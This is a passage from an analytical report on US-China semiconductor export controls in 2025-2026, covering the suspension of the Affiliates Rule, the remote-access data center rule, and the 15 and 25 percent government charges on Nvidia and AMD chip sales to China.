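The White House seems to have changed its wording. An early South China Morning Post report described the general licenses as removing controls imposed in April 2025 and October 2022, while the current White House text reads "since 2023".

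The governments also differed on what the United States received in return for suspending the Affiliates Rule. MOFCOM paired that suspension with the suspension of China's October 9 controls in a single point. The White House listed it among American actions without tying it to any particular Chinese concession. The Chinese version is therefore the clearer evidence of a direct exchange.

Both accounts show that the bargain extended well beyond technology. The United States cut its fentanyl-related tariff on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points and suspended measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding for a year. According to the White House, China would:

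- suspend the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since March 2025;
- suspend or remove other retaliation, including the listing of certain American companies on its end-user and unreliable entity lists;
- end its investigations of American companies in the semiconductor supply chain;
- help restart shipments from Nexperia's Chinese plants;
- buy at least 12 million metric tons of American soybeans in the last two months of 2025, and 25 million in each of the next three years.

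MOFCOM mentioned farm trade but gave no figures. It also mentioned American commitments on investment and a promise to resolve issues over TikTok, neither of which the White House included.

China's suspension of its export control list was a partial concession because it replaced a ban with a licensing system. According to Xinhua, exporters who want to supply the 16 American entities must still apply to MOFCOM, which will grant licenses to those that meet its requirements. Officials can therefore still refuse or delay individual shipments.

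BIS formally kept control of the Affiliates Rule. Paul, Weiss (2025) told clients that BIS had said it would continue to assess the security interests involved, and that the requirements would return automatically in November 2026 unless BIS acted. But China expected a say in what happened next. MOFCOM called the suspension "an important step" in carrying out the Kuala Lumpur agreement and said the two countries would keep discussing what should follow it, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025). BIS had justified the rule by the risk of diversion, but the rule was now a subject of trade talks with the country whose companies it restricted.

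### Two more months

The suspension was due to run out in November 2026, but both governments extended it. Ganglani reports that Bessent had announced the January 10 date in September. Trump and Xi had met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the results of those meetings as new bodies for trade and investment, a $30 billion framework for reducing tariffs, better communication about AI risks and a longer truce. The list includes no new agreement on chips, but extending the truce meant extending the suspension of export controls on both sides, so those controls were part of the negotiation.

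BIS put off the Affiliates Rule until the same date. In its notice, BIS set out its legal authority and explained why it did not have to seek public comment first, but it gave no reason for the extension and reported no results from the security assessment it had promised a year earlier. It had not considered the comments it received on the original rule and left them for future rulemaking.

On the same day, November 9, China extended the suspension of its October 2025 controls to January 10, along with a broader suspension of tariffs and other trade measures, AsiaOne reported. MOFCOM also continued the relief for the 16 American entities for two months, which Xinhua attributed to an agreement in the eighth round of trade talks with the United States.

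On November 24 China extended its suspension of a 2024 ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and certain very hard materials to the United States. The suspension also covers stricter reviews of graphite exports and now runs to January 27, 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

| Measure | Imposed | Eased | What the other side did |
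|---|---|---|---|
| US license requirement for chip-design software | May 2025 | Lifted in July 2025 | China resumed licensing magnets for US companies |
| US license requirement for the H20 | April 2025 | Sales approved in August 2025 | Lutnick said the sales were part of the deal on magnets |
| US Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended from November 10, 2025, now to January 10, 2027 | China suspended its October 9 controls, now to the same date |
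| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to 16 US entities | April 2025 | Suspended; extended for two months from November 10, 2026 | The US cut or suspended tariffs under the wider truce |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | 2024 | Suspended from November 2025, now to January 27, 2027 | No specific US measure named; part of the wider easing |

### The remote-access rule and the Shenzhen summit

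A week after extending the truce, the United States tightened its chip controls. On November 16, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, BIS released a rule on overseas data centers. Chinese companies had been able to use American chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centers in other countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center that the exporter knows will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. If a data center starts serving such customers after receiving the chips, its owner or operator needs a license. BIS exempted commercial systems that recommend products or posts, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat.

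The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of computing power that BIS introduced in 2023, according to Morrison Foerster. About 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. BIS adds up the capacity of data centers that share resources, so operators cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work among connected sites.

BIS also began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. BIS warned that it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or add foreign companies involved in evasion to the Entity List.

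Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). MOFCOM said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). American officials presented the rule as enforcement, and BIS said it was meant to stop companies from using data centers in other countries to get around existing restrictions.

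The published terms of the Busan deal do not settle this disagreement. Washington promised to suspend the Affiliates Rule, but neither government's account of the deal includes a US promise not to impose new chip controls. China may be relying on later or private understandings, or on a broader view of what a truce requires.

The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In the opening remarks Ng reports, Trump spoke about Iran, energy shipments and American farmers, and Xi spoke about stable relations. Neither mentioned chips, though they may have discussed them in private. George Chen, a consultant, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls. The disputes over chips remained unresolved. Other analysts thought Trump had gained little from his three meetings with Xi in 2026, while Xi had strengthened his position, according to AsiaOne's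 *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

### Did Washington trade away security, or did it have no choice?

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is the best evidence that Washington gave up security protections in exchange for trade concessions. China promised nothing at Busan that would reduce the risk of diversion, and BIS did not claim that the risk had fallen. The timing of the suspension has since followed the schedule of trade negotiations.

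BIS also reportedly held back other measures against China during the tariff talks, according to the Congressional Research Service. The service adds that some former officials have criticized the administration for negotiating over national security decisions, noting that earlier administrations refused to do so when Beijing tried.

Suspending the Affiliates Rule weakened US export controls somewhat, but advanced AI chips still need a license for any buyer in China, whether or not the buyer is on the Entity List. The rule mattered more for goods that need a license only because of who is buying them, such as less advanced chipmaking tools and ordinary components. Several companies that BIS listed in September 2025 faced accusations of supplying controlled chipmaking equipment to SMIC, and other firms tied to Huawei were still not on the list. Without the rule, BIS has to find such firms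 and list them one at a time.

Defenders of the deal can point to the magnet shortage. A carmaker without magnets has to stop its production line, and the United States could not build enough mines, refineries and magnet plants within months. China's October controls could have spread the disruption to factories around the world. In their view, suspending a six-week-old rule was a small concession to prevent that disruption, especially since BIS could bring the rule back.

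This argument is persuasive for late October, when both governments had already announced their controls, but weaker for September. American officials had known since the spring that China could retaliate with rare earths, yet BIS issued the Affiliates Rule during a tariff truce. China announced its largest expansion of its controls ten days later. If MOFCOM's account of the exchange is right, Washington gave up the Affiliates Rule mainly to remove a threat that the rule had helped provoke.

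China suspended its 2024 restrictions but kept its ban on sending dual-use goods to US military users or for military purposes, as Global Times confirms. The relief therefore helps civilian manufacturers far more than arms makers, who also need rare earths, and this limits the deal's security benefit.

The remote-access rule is the main evidence against the view that the administration simply traded chip controls for rare earths. An administration that put the truce above everything else would not have cut Chinese companies' access to computing power three days before a summit. The restriction is substantial because it applies to data centers anywhere in the world. Morrison Foerster describes the rule as part of BIS's expansion of advanced computing controls since October 2022, which has proceeded "in fits and starts".

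Domestic politics may explain the timing better than a renewed concern for security. Ng reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal. Congress was also pressing for tougher measures. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July senators had been preparing to add three bills on chip exports to China to the annual defense bill.

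The Trump administration had also helped leave the gap open. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted Chinese access to chips through third countries and cloud services. After protests from industry and allied governments, Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce it. The November 2026 rule formally repealed it and imposed some of the same restrictions.

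Washington could still trade the new rule away. BIS reviews license applications case by case, so officials can loosen the rule through licensing without changing its text. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a license, about five weeks after the truce expires. The Treasury Department, whose secretary had announced the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, helped write the new rule.

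The truce has survived the rule so far. China extended the suspension of its gallium and germanium ban a week after threatening countermeasures. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Ganglani that the main issue was what it would take to extend the truce beyond January, and that the talks might go up to the deadline. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

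## How did the 15 percent charge on H20 and MI308 sales come about?

The US government sought payment from Nvidia, as well as magnets from China, in return for allowing H20 sales there. In August 2025, a month after Nvidia said it would get export licenses, Trump said the company had agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308. By November the government had not published a rule requiring the payment. Nvidia went on to sell only about $60 million of H20 chips under the licenses.

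### The April restriction

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast data moves between memory and processor), its interconnect bandwidth (how fast data moves between chips), or a combination of the two. The government was now restricting the features in which the H20 was still strong.

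Officials told Nvidia that they wanted to address the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. On April 14 they added that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future". There was some evidence for the concern about supercomputers. A group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* wrote that the Chinese technology company Tencent had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large AI model, "very likely in breach" of existing controls on supercomputers.

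AMD received a similar notice about the MI308. A Commerce Department spokesperson said the department was acting on Trump's directive to safeguard national and economic security, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China*. The government imposed both requirements through "is-informed" letters to the companies, so it could relax them without amending a published regulation.

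The restriction left Nvidia with chips that it had made or ordered for Chinese customers and could no longer count on selling. It first estimated the cost at up to $5.5 billion and eventually recorded a charge of $4.5 billion. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the same quarter, about a tenth of its total revenue. AMD expected the restriction to result in charges of up to $800 million.

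### From a promise to a price

In July Nvidia and AMD announced that Washington would let them resume sales. Officials began reviewing H20 license applications late that month. By then Lutnick had described the H20 as part of the deal on rare earth magnets, and nobody had publicly mentioned a payment by the companies.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House in early August. Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) quotes the account of the conversation that Trump gave reporters on August 11. Trump said that Huang asked to sell the H20 in China, and that he told Huang he wanted Nvidia to pay the United States something "because I'm giving you a release" from the restrictions. By Trump's account, he asked for 20 percent and they settled on 15.

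Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) had reported the terms for Bloomberg the day before, citing an unnamed source who said the two companies had agreed to the payments to get their licenses. A US official also confirmed the 15 percent figure to Reuters, according to RTÉ's *Nvidia, AMD to pay 15% of China chip sale revenues to US*.

If Lutnick's and Trump's accounts are both right, Washington sought magnets from China in July and cash from the sellers in August in exchange for the same concession. It asked for the cash after it had already said it would grant the licenses, so it is hard to argue that the payment persuaded officials to accept the security risk.

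A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that some of the bureau's career staff, including lawyers, learned of the arrangement from the news. The president had announced the decision before the department responsible for it had worked out the details, as he had with ZTE in 2018.

### An "expectation"

A BIS official said the payment was not a condition of the licenses. If so, a company that shipped chips without paying would have broken an understanding with the president but not the terms of its license. His administration could still withdraw the license or refuse the next one.

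Nvidia chose its words carefully in its reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, where a company can be liable for misleading investors. In its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2025), filed in late August, Nvidia wrote that US officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 percent of revenue from licensed H20 sales, but that the government had not published a regulation to that effect. Nvidia did not say it had agreed to pay. It warned that any such request could lead to lawsuits, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay.

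Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* for the three months to late October stated that officials now expected "15% or more" from licensed sales of Nvidia's products generally, not only the H20. There was still no regulation. Officials were therefore treating the August figure as a minimum and had extended the idea to chips that Nvidia did not yet have permission to sell in China.

The public also did not know when the companies would pay, which agency would collect the money or how anyone would check the sales figures. Craig Singleton, a former US official at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said in August that the administration still seemed to be working out the details (Export Compliance Daily, *US-Nvidia Chip Revenue-Sharing Deal Is 'as Clear as Mud,' Former Official Says*, 2025).

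### What the companies sold, and whether they paid

In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on August 27, finance chief Colette Kress said that some Chinese customers had received licenses but that Nvidia had not yet shipped them anything. She said the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the following quarter if "geopolitical issues" eased. The government's 15 percent share of those sales would have been $300 million to $750 million.

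Actual sales were tiny by comparison. By November Nvidia had earned about $50 million from the H20 under the licenses. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* puts the total for the financial year ending in January 2026 at about $60 million. Fifteen percent of that is about $9 million. Nvidia did not say how many chips it sold, but at an assumed price of $12,000 each, $60 million would buy about 5,000. In the quarter before the licenses arrived, the company had earned about $650 million by selling H20s to a single customer outside China, but the 15 percent charge did not apply because that sale did not need a license.

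Nvidia probably paid nothing on its first $50 million of sales, though it did not say so outright. In its November report, it described the payment as something that might happen if the government "implements a regulation" requiring it, which would be odd wording if it had already started paying. In its summary of the full year, it gave the H20 sales figure without mentioning the 15 percent.

AMD sold much more, reporting about $390 million in MI308 revenue from China for the last quarter of 2025. The government's 15 percent share of that would be about $58.5 million. On December 4, 2025, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company had licenses for some MI308 shipments to China and was prepared to pay the 15 percent if it made them, according to Reuters' *Lisa Su Says AMD Ready to Pay 15% Tax on Exports* (2025). It remains unclear whether AMD paid.

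### What the charge would do to $100 million of sales

If Nvidia sells $100 million worth of H20s in China, the government receives $15 million, because the charge applies to revenue, not profit. The effect on Nvidia depends on its gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after the cost of making the goods. Nvidia does not publish a margin for the H20, so this example uses the company-wide margin of 72.4 percent it reported for the quarter ending in July 2025. It also assumes that Nvidia cannot raise its price and counts the charge as a cost of the sale.

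| | Without the charge | With the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 million | $100 million |
| Cost of the chips | $27.6 million | $27.6 million |
| Payment to the government | None | $15 million |
| Gross profit | $72.4 million | $57.4 million |
| Gross margin | 72.4 percent | 57.4 percent |

The margin falls by 15 percentage points and gross profit by about a fifth. To earn the same profit on the same number of chips, Nvidia would have to raise its price by almost 18 percent, since the government would also take 15 percent of the increase. Nvidia told investors that it might not be able to pass any of the charge on to customers.

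A seller with a lower margin would lose a larger share of its profit to the charge. At a 50 percent gross margin, a 15 percent charge on $100 million of sales would take $15 million, or 30 percent of gross profit.

The example also helps explain why Nvidia might accept the terms. It would make a gross profit of $57 million instead of none. The company had also already written down much of its H20 inventory, so selling those chips, even with the charge, would recover some of the money it had lost in April.

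### The case for the charge and the objections to it

Trump gave two reasons for the deal. He called the H20 "obsolete" and said China already had the same thing under "a different name", so selling it would do little harm. He also thought the country should get something for releasing Nvidia from a restriction. On this view, the public deserved a share of the company's gain from a decision that only the government could make.

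Other officials called the H20 "heavily deprecated" and stressed that the United States still restricted its most advanced chips. Trump described Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip as "super duper advanced" but said he might allow sales of a weaker version, and that Huang was coming back to discuss it.

Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" that the government could extend to other industries. Fortune (2025) reported that officials like him were presenting it as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China.

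Lawmakers in both parties objected to this prospect. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said the government should not give itself an incentive to license technology that would improve China's AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that if the sales endangered national security, the government should ban them rather than profit from them. He said the deal signaled to China and US allies that American security principles were "negotiable for the right fee".

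Former officials raised more practical problems. Peter Harrell, who worked on Biden's National Security Council, said agencies would have an incentive to approve harmful exports "because they want the cash". Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing at the Commerce Department under Biden, feared the process might not treat all companies fairly. Jeannette Chu, a former BIS adviser, asked how the administration would make sure officials still judged applications on the facts. Several former officials also doubted the charge was legal, because the Constitution forbids export taxes and ECRA forbids license fees.

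Singleton said the deal "monetizes risk." The H20 was still better than anything China was known to be able to build, he said, so calling it "heavily deprecated" missed the point. He also expected the deal to confuse allies, since Washington had urged many of them not to sell advanced technology to China.

The administration's two reasons do not depend on each other. If the H20 was harmless, the government could have dropped the license requirement without charging anything. The chip had not changed since April, when officials told Nvidia it was dangerous, and if they were right, a payment to the US government did not make it safer. Trump's second reason is more consistent, but it treats the license as an asset for the government to sell, which worried the critics.

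Nvidia made a different argument for selling in China. A spokesperson said that America must not repeat its loss of leadership in 5G, and that American technology could become the world standard for AI if the country competed. This argument supports allowing the sales but not charging for them, because a charge that led Nvidia to raise its prices would make Chinese chips more attractive.

### Beijing discourages buyers

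Chinese demand was already in doubt when Trump and Huang agreed on the 15 percent charge. On July 31, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20. American lawmakers had proposed requiring built-in features in Nvidia's chips, and the Chinese government publicly asked whether the H20 had hidden vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied this but told investors the questions had discouraged customers.

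Chinese pressure on Nvidia increased over the following months. In August Nvidia reported that the Chinese government had encouraged customers to buy from Chinese competitors and might restrict purchases of Nvidia's chips. In September China's competition regulator issued a preliminary finding against Nvidia that faulted it for selling Chinese customers weaker chips, as US law required. By November Nvidia reported that the government had restricted customers from "purchasing, importing, or using" its data center products, including those designed for China to comply with US rules. China had also announced efficiency standards for chips in new and renovated data centers, which Nvidia feared could exclude some of its products.

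Beijing may have had real security concerns, given the proposals in Congress. But it encouraged buyers to choose Chinese chips, which suggests that it also wanted to build up its own industry. The restrictions did not stop all sales of American AI chips, since AMD earned its $390 million from the MI308 at the end of the year.

The American license was of little use to Nvidia, however. In November the company told investors that it could not offer a competitive data center chip that both governments would approve, and that it was "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese market. In August 2026 its forecast for the next quarter still included no revenue from data center processors in China.

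## How did the 25 percent charge on H200 sales work, and what did it bring in?

In December 2025, when Nvidia could sell hardly any H20s in China, Trump said it could sell the much stronger H200 there if the US government received 25 percent of the sales. This time the administration created a legal way to collect the money. A BIS rule of January 2026 required the chips to pass through an American laboratory before export, and a new tariff applied when they entered the United States. BIS approved the sale of nearly 880,000 AI chips to China in six months, but far fewer reached their buyers. Nvidia sold about $2.4 billion of H200s to China in one quarter, then stopped shipping them in November 2026. The charge on that quarter's sales would have yielded up to $600 million.

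### From 50 percent to 25

On December 1, 2026, Huang described the negotiation in a closed interview with members of two House committees, which released the transcript three days later. Nvidia had ousted him as chief executive and then reinstated him before the interview, according to CBS News' *House lawmakers release Jensen Huang transcript from interview with Nvidia CEO* (2026).

"President Trump started at 50 percent," Huang testified (Cameron 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Huang thought that was too high and suggested 15 percent, the rate Trump had announced for the H20 in August. "And then when he decided 25 percent, I accepted that," Huang said. His wording suggests that they bargained over the opening figures but Trump set the final one. Wingfield also reports the 50 percent request in *Huang Says Trump Asked for 50% of Nvidia China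 Chip Sales*.

This account is consistent with the "15% or more" that Nvidia reported to investors in November 2025, because the rate for a stronger chip may not have been settled by then.

In the published accounts, neither man based his figure on the danger of selling the chips. A fee meant to pay for inspections, by contrast, would depend on their cost. Huang said Trump saw the sales as an "opportunity for the United States", and he himself called access to China "a big gift". He estimated that the Chinese market Nvidia had left behind was worth about $100 billion a year. Sales on that scale would have brought the government $25 billion a year at the agreed rate. Huang also said Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for 25 percent on its more advanced Blackwell chips.

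There may be few written records to check Huang's account against. He told the committees that he regularly deletes his text messages, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). He also said repeatedly that he could not recall his communications with the administration in detail. The White House Counsel's Office had emailed his team beforehand, urging him to be "thoughtful" in his answers. His lawyer said the office had not told them to withhold anything.

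Nvidia also donated to Trump's new White House ballroom shortly before Trump allowed H200 sales, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Meeks said Huang had stated that the administration asked for the donation. The newsletter The Intellectualist puts it at $25 million (*Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales*, 2026). The timing alone does not show that the donation influenced the decision, and Meeks did not say that Huang had described an exchange of the donation for approval.

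### Why the payment became a tariff

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, apparently thought the 15 percent charge on H20 sales was illegal. Teter gave the House committee an interview the day after Huang's, and Meeks said afterwards that Teter had expressed this view and that Nvidia had used a workaround for the H200, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026). In The Intellectualist's fuller version of Meeks's account, Teter warned the company that giving its profits directly to the government had no legal or constitutional basis, and the administration then devised the tariff.

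These are secondhand reports from a political opponent of the administration. But they would explain why Nvidia told investors only of an "expectation" that it would pay for H20 sales, and why the administration kept the idea of a payment but changed how it would be made.

The new method uses Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security, including through tariffs. Customs officers already collect import duties, so the government no longer had to decide which agency would collect the money or how to verify the amount. But an import tariff applies only to goods entering the United States, so chips sold to China had to pass through the country first instead of going straight from Taiwan to Chinese buyers.

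### What the January rule requires

BIS published its rule on January 15, 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial for H200-class chips with case-by-case review, as long as the exporter meets certain conditions. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* quotes four of them:

- the United States has a sufficient supply of the chip;
- making chips for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American customers;
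- the buyer has shown that it has sufficient security procedures;
- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chip's performance.

The rule also caps a company's shipments of each chip to China at half the amount it has sold for use in the United States, measured by processing performance.

The supply and volume conditions mainly protect American customers, who might otherwise have to compete with Chinese buyers for scarce chips. They also preserve some of the US lead in computing power, which was one purpose of the original controls. The condition on security procedures most directly concerns what happens to the chips in China. Laboratory testing can confirm that a chip is no more powerful than its maker says, but it cannot show who will use it.

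BIS could have let an independent laboratory in Taiwan do the testing. US officials can supervise an American laboratory more easily, which helps if they distrust the seller or expect someone to tamper with the chips. But nobody had accused Nvidia of misstating the H200's performance, and the tariff is possible only because the laboratory is in the United States.

Chinese buyers had a chance to comment on the security conditions for H200 sales. Around early 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, sent draft conditions to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter shared them with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps Tencent and Baidu. The companies sent back edits, which Teter combined into a single position. At Kessler's request,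 he then joined a call between US government departments to explain what the companies wanted.

The committee's Republican majority described this as Chinese military companies helping to write US security conditions. That overstates the testimony, which does not establish that BIS accepted any of the edits. BIS often negotiates conditions with license applicants, and buyers have to be able to meet the terms. Still, Washington imposed these conditions because it did not fully trust the buyers, and the seller, which stood to gain from looser terms, presented the buyers' case to the officials.

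Teter also confirmed that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to sell H200s through two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix. The House Foreign Affairs Committee describes both as reported front companies. When members asked about reports that the two might be involved in smuggling, Teter questioned whether it mattered if chips were diverted within China. Such diversion matters under the licensing rule because BIS approves particular buyers based on their own security procedures. If a chip moves to another Chinese company, BIS has not reviewed the new recipient.

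According to Meeks, Teter did not know of Nvidia checking where H200s were after it shipped them. The Commerce Department has defended the rule by saying it "imposes significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. But without checks after delivery, officials have to rely heavily on what buyers promised beforehand.

### A tariff on two chips

Trump signed Proclamation 11002 on January 14, 2026, and the tariff took effect the next day. The tariff applies to chips whose performance falls within one of two narrow ranges, and to products containing those chips. The proclamation does not name the H200 or AMD's MI325X.

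Each range has two measures. The first is total processing performance, which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the values it works on. The H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit values, so its score is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The second measure is memory bandwidth, in gigabytes per second.

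| | Processing performance that the tariff covers | Chip's score | Memory bandwidth that the tariff covers | Chip's bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 14,000 to 17,500 | About 15,800 | 4,500 to 5,000 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 to 21,100 | About 20,900 | 5,800 to 6,200 | 6,000 |

The older H100 has the same processing score as the H200, but the tariff doesn't cover it because its memory is slower. The H20's score is far too low for the tariff to apply. Nvidia's main Blackwell chips for data centers score too high, and Trump would need a new proclamation to charge for them in the same way.

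According to White & Case, an H200 is exempt from this tariff if the importer intends it for one of seven uses: American data centers, repairs and replacements in the United States, research and development, startups, consumer electronics, civil industry such as factory robotics, and the public sector. All seven are domestic uses, and they cover most of what an American buyer might do with the chip, but they don't include sale to China. White & Case conclude that the tariff is meant for H200 and MI325X chips that enter for testing and then leave for China.

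Officially, the tariff responds to a BIS investigation into semiconductor imports that opened in April 2025. BIS sent Trump its report on December 22, two weeks after he announced the 25 percent charge. According to the proclamation, the investigation found that the United States could not make enough chips to meet its own demand and depended on foreign suppliers. But the tariff exempts the foreign chips that Americans use and applies to those about to leave the country.

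The administration could answer that taxing chips for American data centers would slow construction of the centers and weaken the country. The proclamation says the exemptions cover imports that help build up the US technology supply chain. It also orders trade negotiations over semiconductors and says much broader tariffs may follow, with relief for companies that invest in American production. On this view, the January tariff was a small first step. Even so, a tax on chips bound for China does little to reduce American dependence on factories in Taiwan.

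### One chip's route to China

Suppose Nvidia sells an H200 to a Chinese internet company for $27,000, an assumed price, and that customs officers accept this as the chip's value. The sale goes through these steps:

1. A factory in Taiwan makes the chip. The United States collects nothing at this stage, although the foreign direct product rule already gives BIS control over where the chip may go.
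2. The chip arrives in the United States for testing. The importer declares that it falls within the tariff's technical range and that no exemption applies. **The duty falls here: 25 percent of $27,000, or $6,750.**
3. An independent laboratory tests the chip's performance.
4. The chip leaves for China under a BIS license. The United States charges nothing on the export and does not refund the import duty.
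5. The chip reaches China, where the buyer also needs its own government to let it in.

If the same chip were going to a data center in Texas, the importer would claim the data center exemption at the second step and would not owe the $6,750.

The proclamation rules out drawback, a refund that importers can often claim on duty they paid for goods they later export. Without that ban, Nvidia could reclaim the money as soon as the chip left for China, and the charge would raise almost nothing.

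It also limits the use of foreign trade zones, areas on US soil where companies can store or process goods before paying duty. A covered chip must enter a zone under a status that fixes its tariff classification, so its owner cannot lower the duty by changing the product there.

The proclamation may leave another way around the duty. According to White & Case, it keeps in place the special rules in Chapter 98 of the US tariff schedule. One of those rules lets importers bring in articles for testing duty-free, under a bond, if they export them afterwards. H200s sent to an American laboratory for testing seem to fit that rule. But Nvidia had little reason to try it, because Huang had personally accepted the 25 percent and the company needed more licenses from the same administration.

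The tariff replaces most other tariffs on the chip. When it took effect, importers of covered chips from Taiwan did not also have to pay the "reciprocal" tariff that Trump had imposed on Taiwanese goods, so the total tariff stayed at the 25 percent he had announced.

### What BIS approved

From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked BIS for permission to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter. The figures come from license records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made public in the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Cameron reports that nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s. The total also includes AMD chips such as the MI325X.

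Four of the buyers are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have ties to China's military. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) gives their allocations.

| Buyer on the Pentagon's list | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |
| Total | 272,000 |

These companies account for 31 percent of the approvals. Chris McGuire, a former US official who works on technology competition with China, called it "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the chips sent to China had gone to such companies, and doubted that Commerce had seriously reviewed the security risks. But the 31 percent is a share of approvals, and nobody has published a similar breakdown of the chips that arrived.

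Nvidia said that its approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". BIS left about three-quarters of the requested chips unapproved, but this is weak evidence that it was strict, since companies may ask for more than they expect to sell and some applications may still have been pending. The approved quantity was also large relative to the rule's volume limit. To ship all 580,000 H200s within that limit, Nvidia would need to have sold about 1.16 million for use in the United States.

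### What reached China

Shipments were slow to begin. In May 2026 Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about 10 Chinese companies to buy the H200 but none had received any. That month Huang said Nvidia's forecast included no sales to China, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. In July Kessler told the House committee that shipments had begun but there had been "very few".

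By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which had blocked imports of the H200, much as it had steered buyers away from the H20 the year before. It eased the block in August, and the first significant deliveries followed. Several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to a later Reuters report that AsiaOne cites.

China therefore let in some chips while keeping out most of what BIS had approved. This may have suited Beijing, because China's internet companies got some of the computing power they wanted and Chinese chipmakers kept most of the market. It also gave the Chinese government considerable influence over how much money Washington collected, since chips that Chinese companies could not import were unlikely to be sold.

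Nvidia's H200 sales to China came to about $2.4 billion in one quarter. At the assumed price of $27,000 per chip, that is about 89,000 chips, or 15 percent of the H200s that BIS approved by the end of May. This fits reasonably well with the Reuters report, since nine companies with 10,000 chips each would have 90,000.

In mid-November EconoTimes carried a much higher estimate, that 600,000 chips were in Hong Kong waiting to be shipped onward, and reported that China had yet to approve imports on a large scale. The estimate is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips would have needed licenses to get there, and 600,000 is more than the total number of H200s BIS had approved by May. They would be worth about $16 billion at the assumed price, several times Nvidia's reported sales. BIS may have approved more after May, and chips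 can sit in a warehouse before the seller records a sale, but the estimate needs stronger evidence.

When Mast released the license records on November 19, Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that "despite receiving some licenses, we have since stopped shipping H200s to China". The halt came during the scandal in which Huang had temporarily lost his job, when Congress was scrutinizing Nvidia's Chinese customers and smuggling. Nvidia described the halt as its own decision, so it could presumably resume shipments while its licenses remain valid, if Beijing lets the chips in.

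### How much money the charge raised

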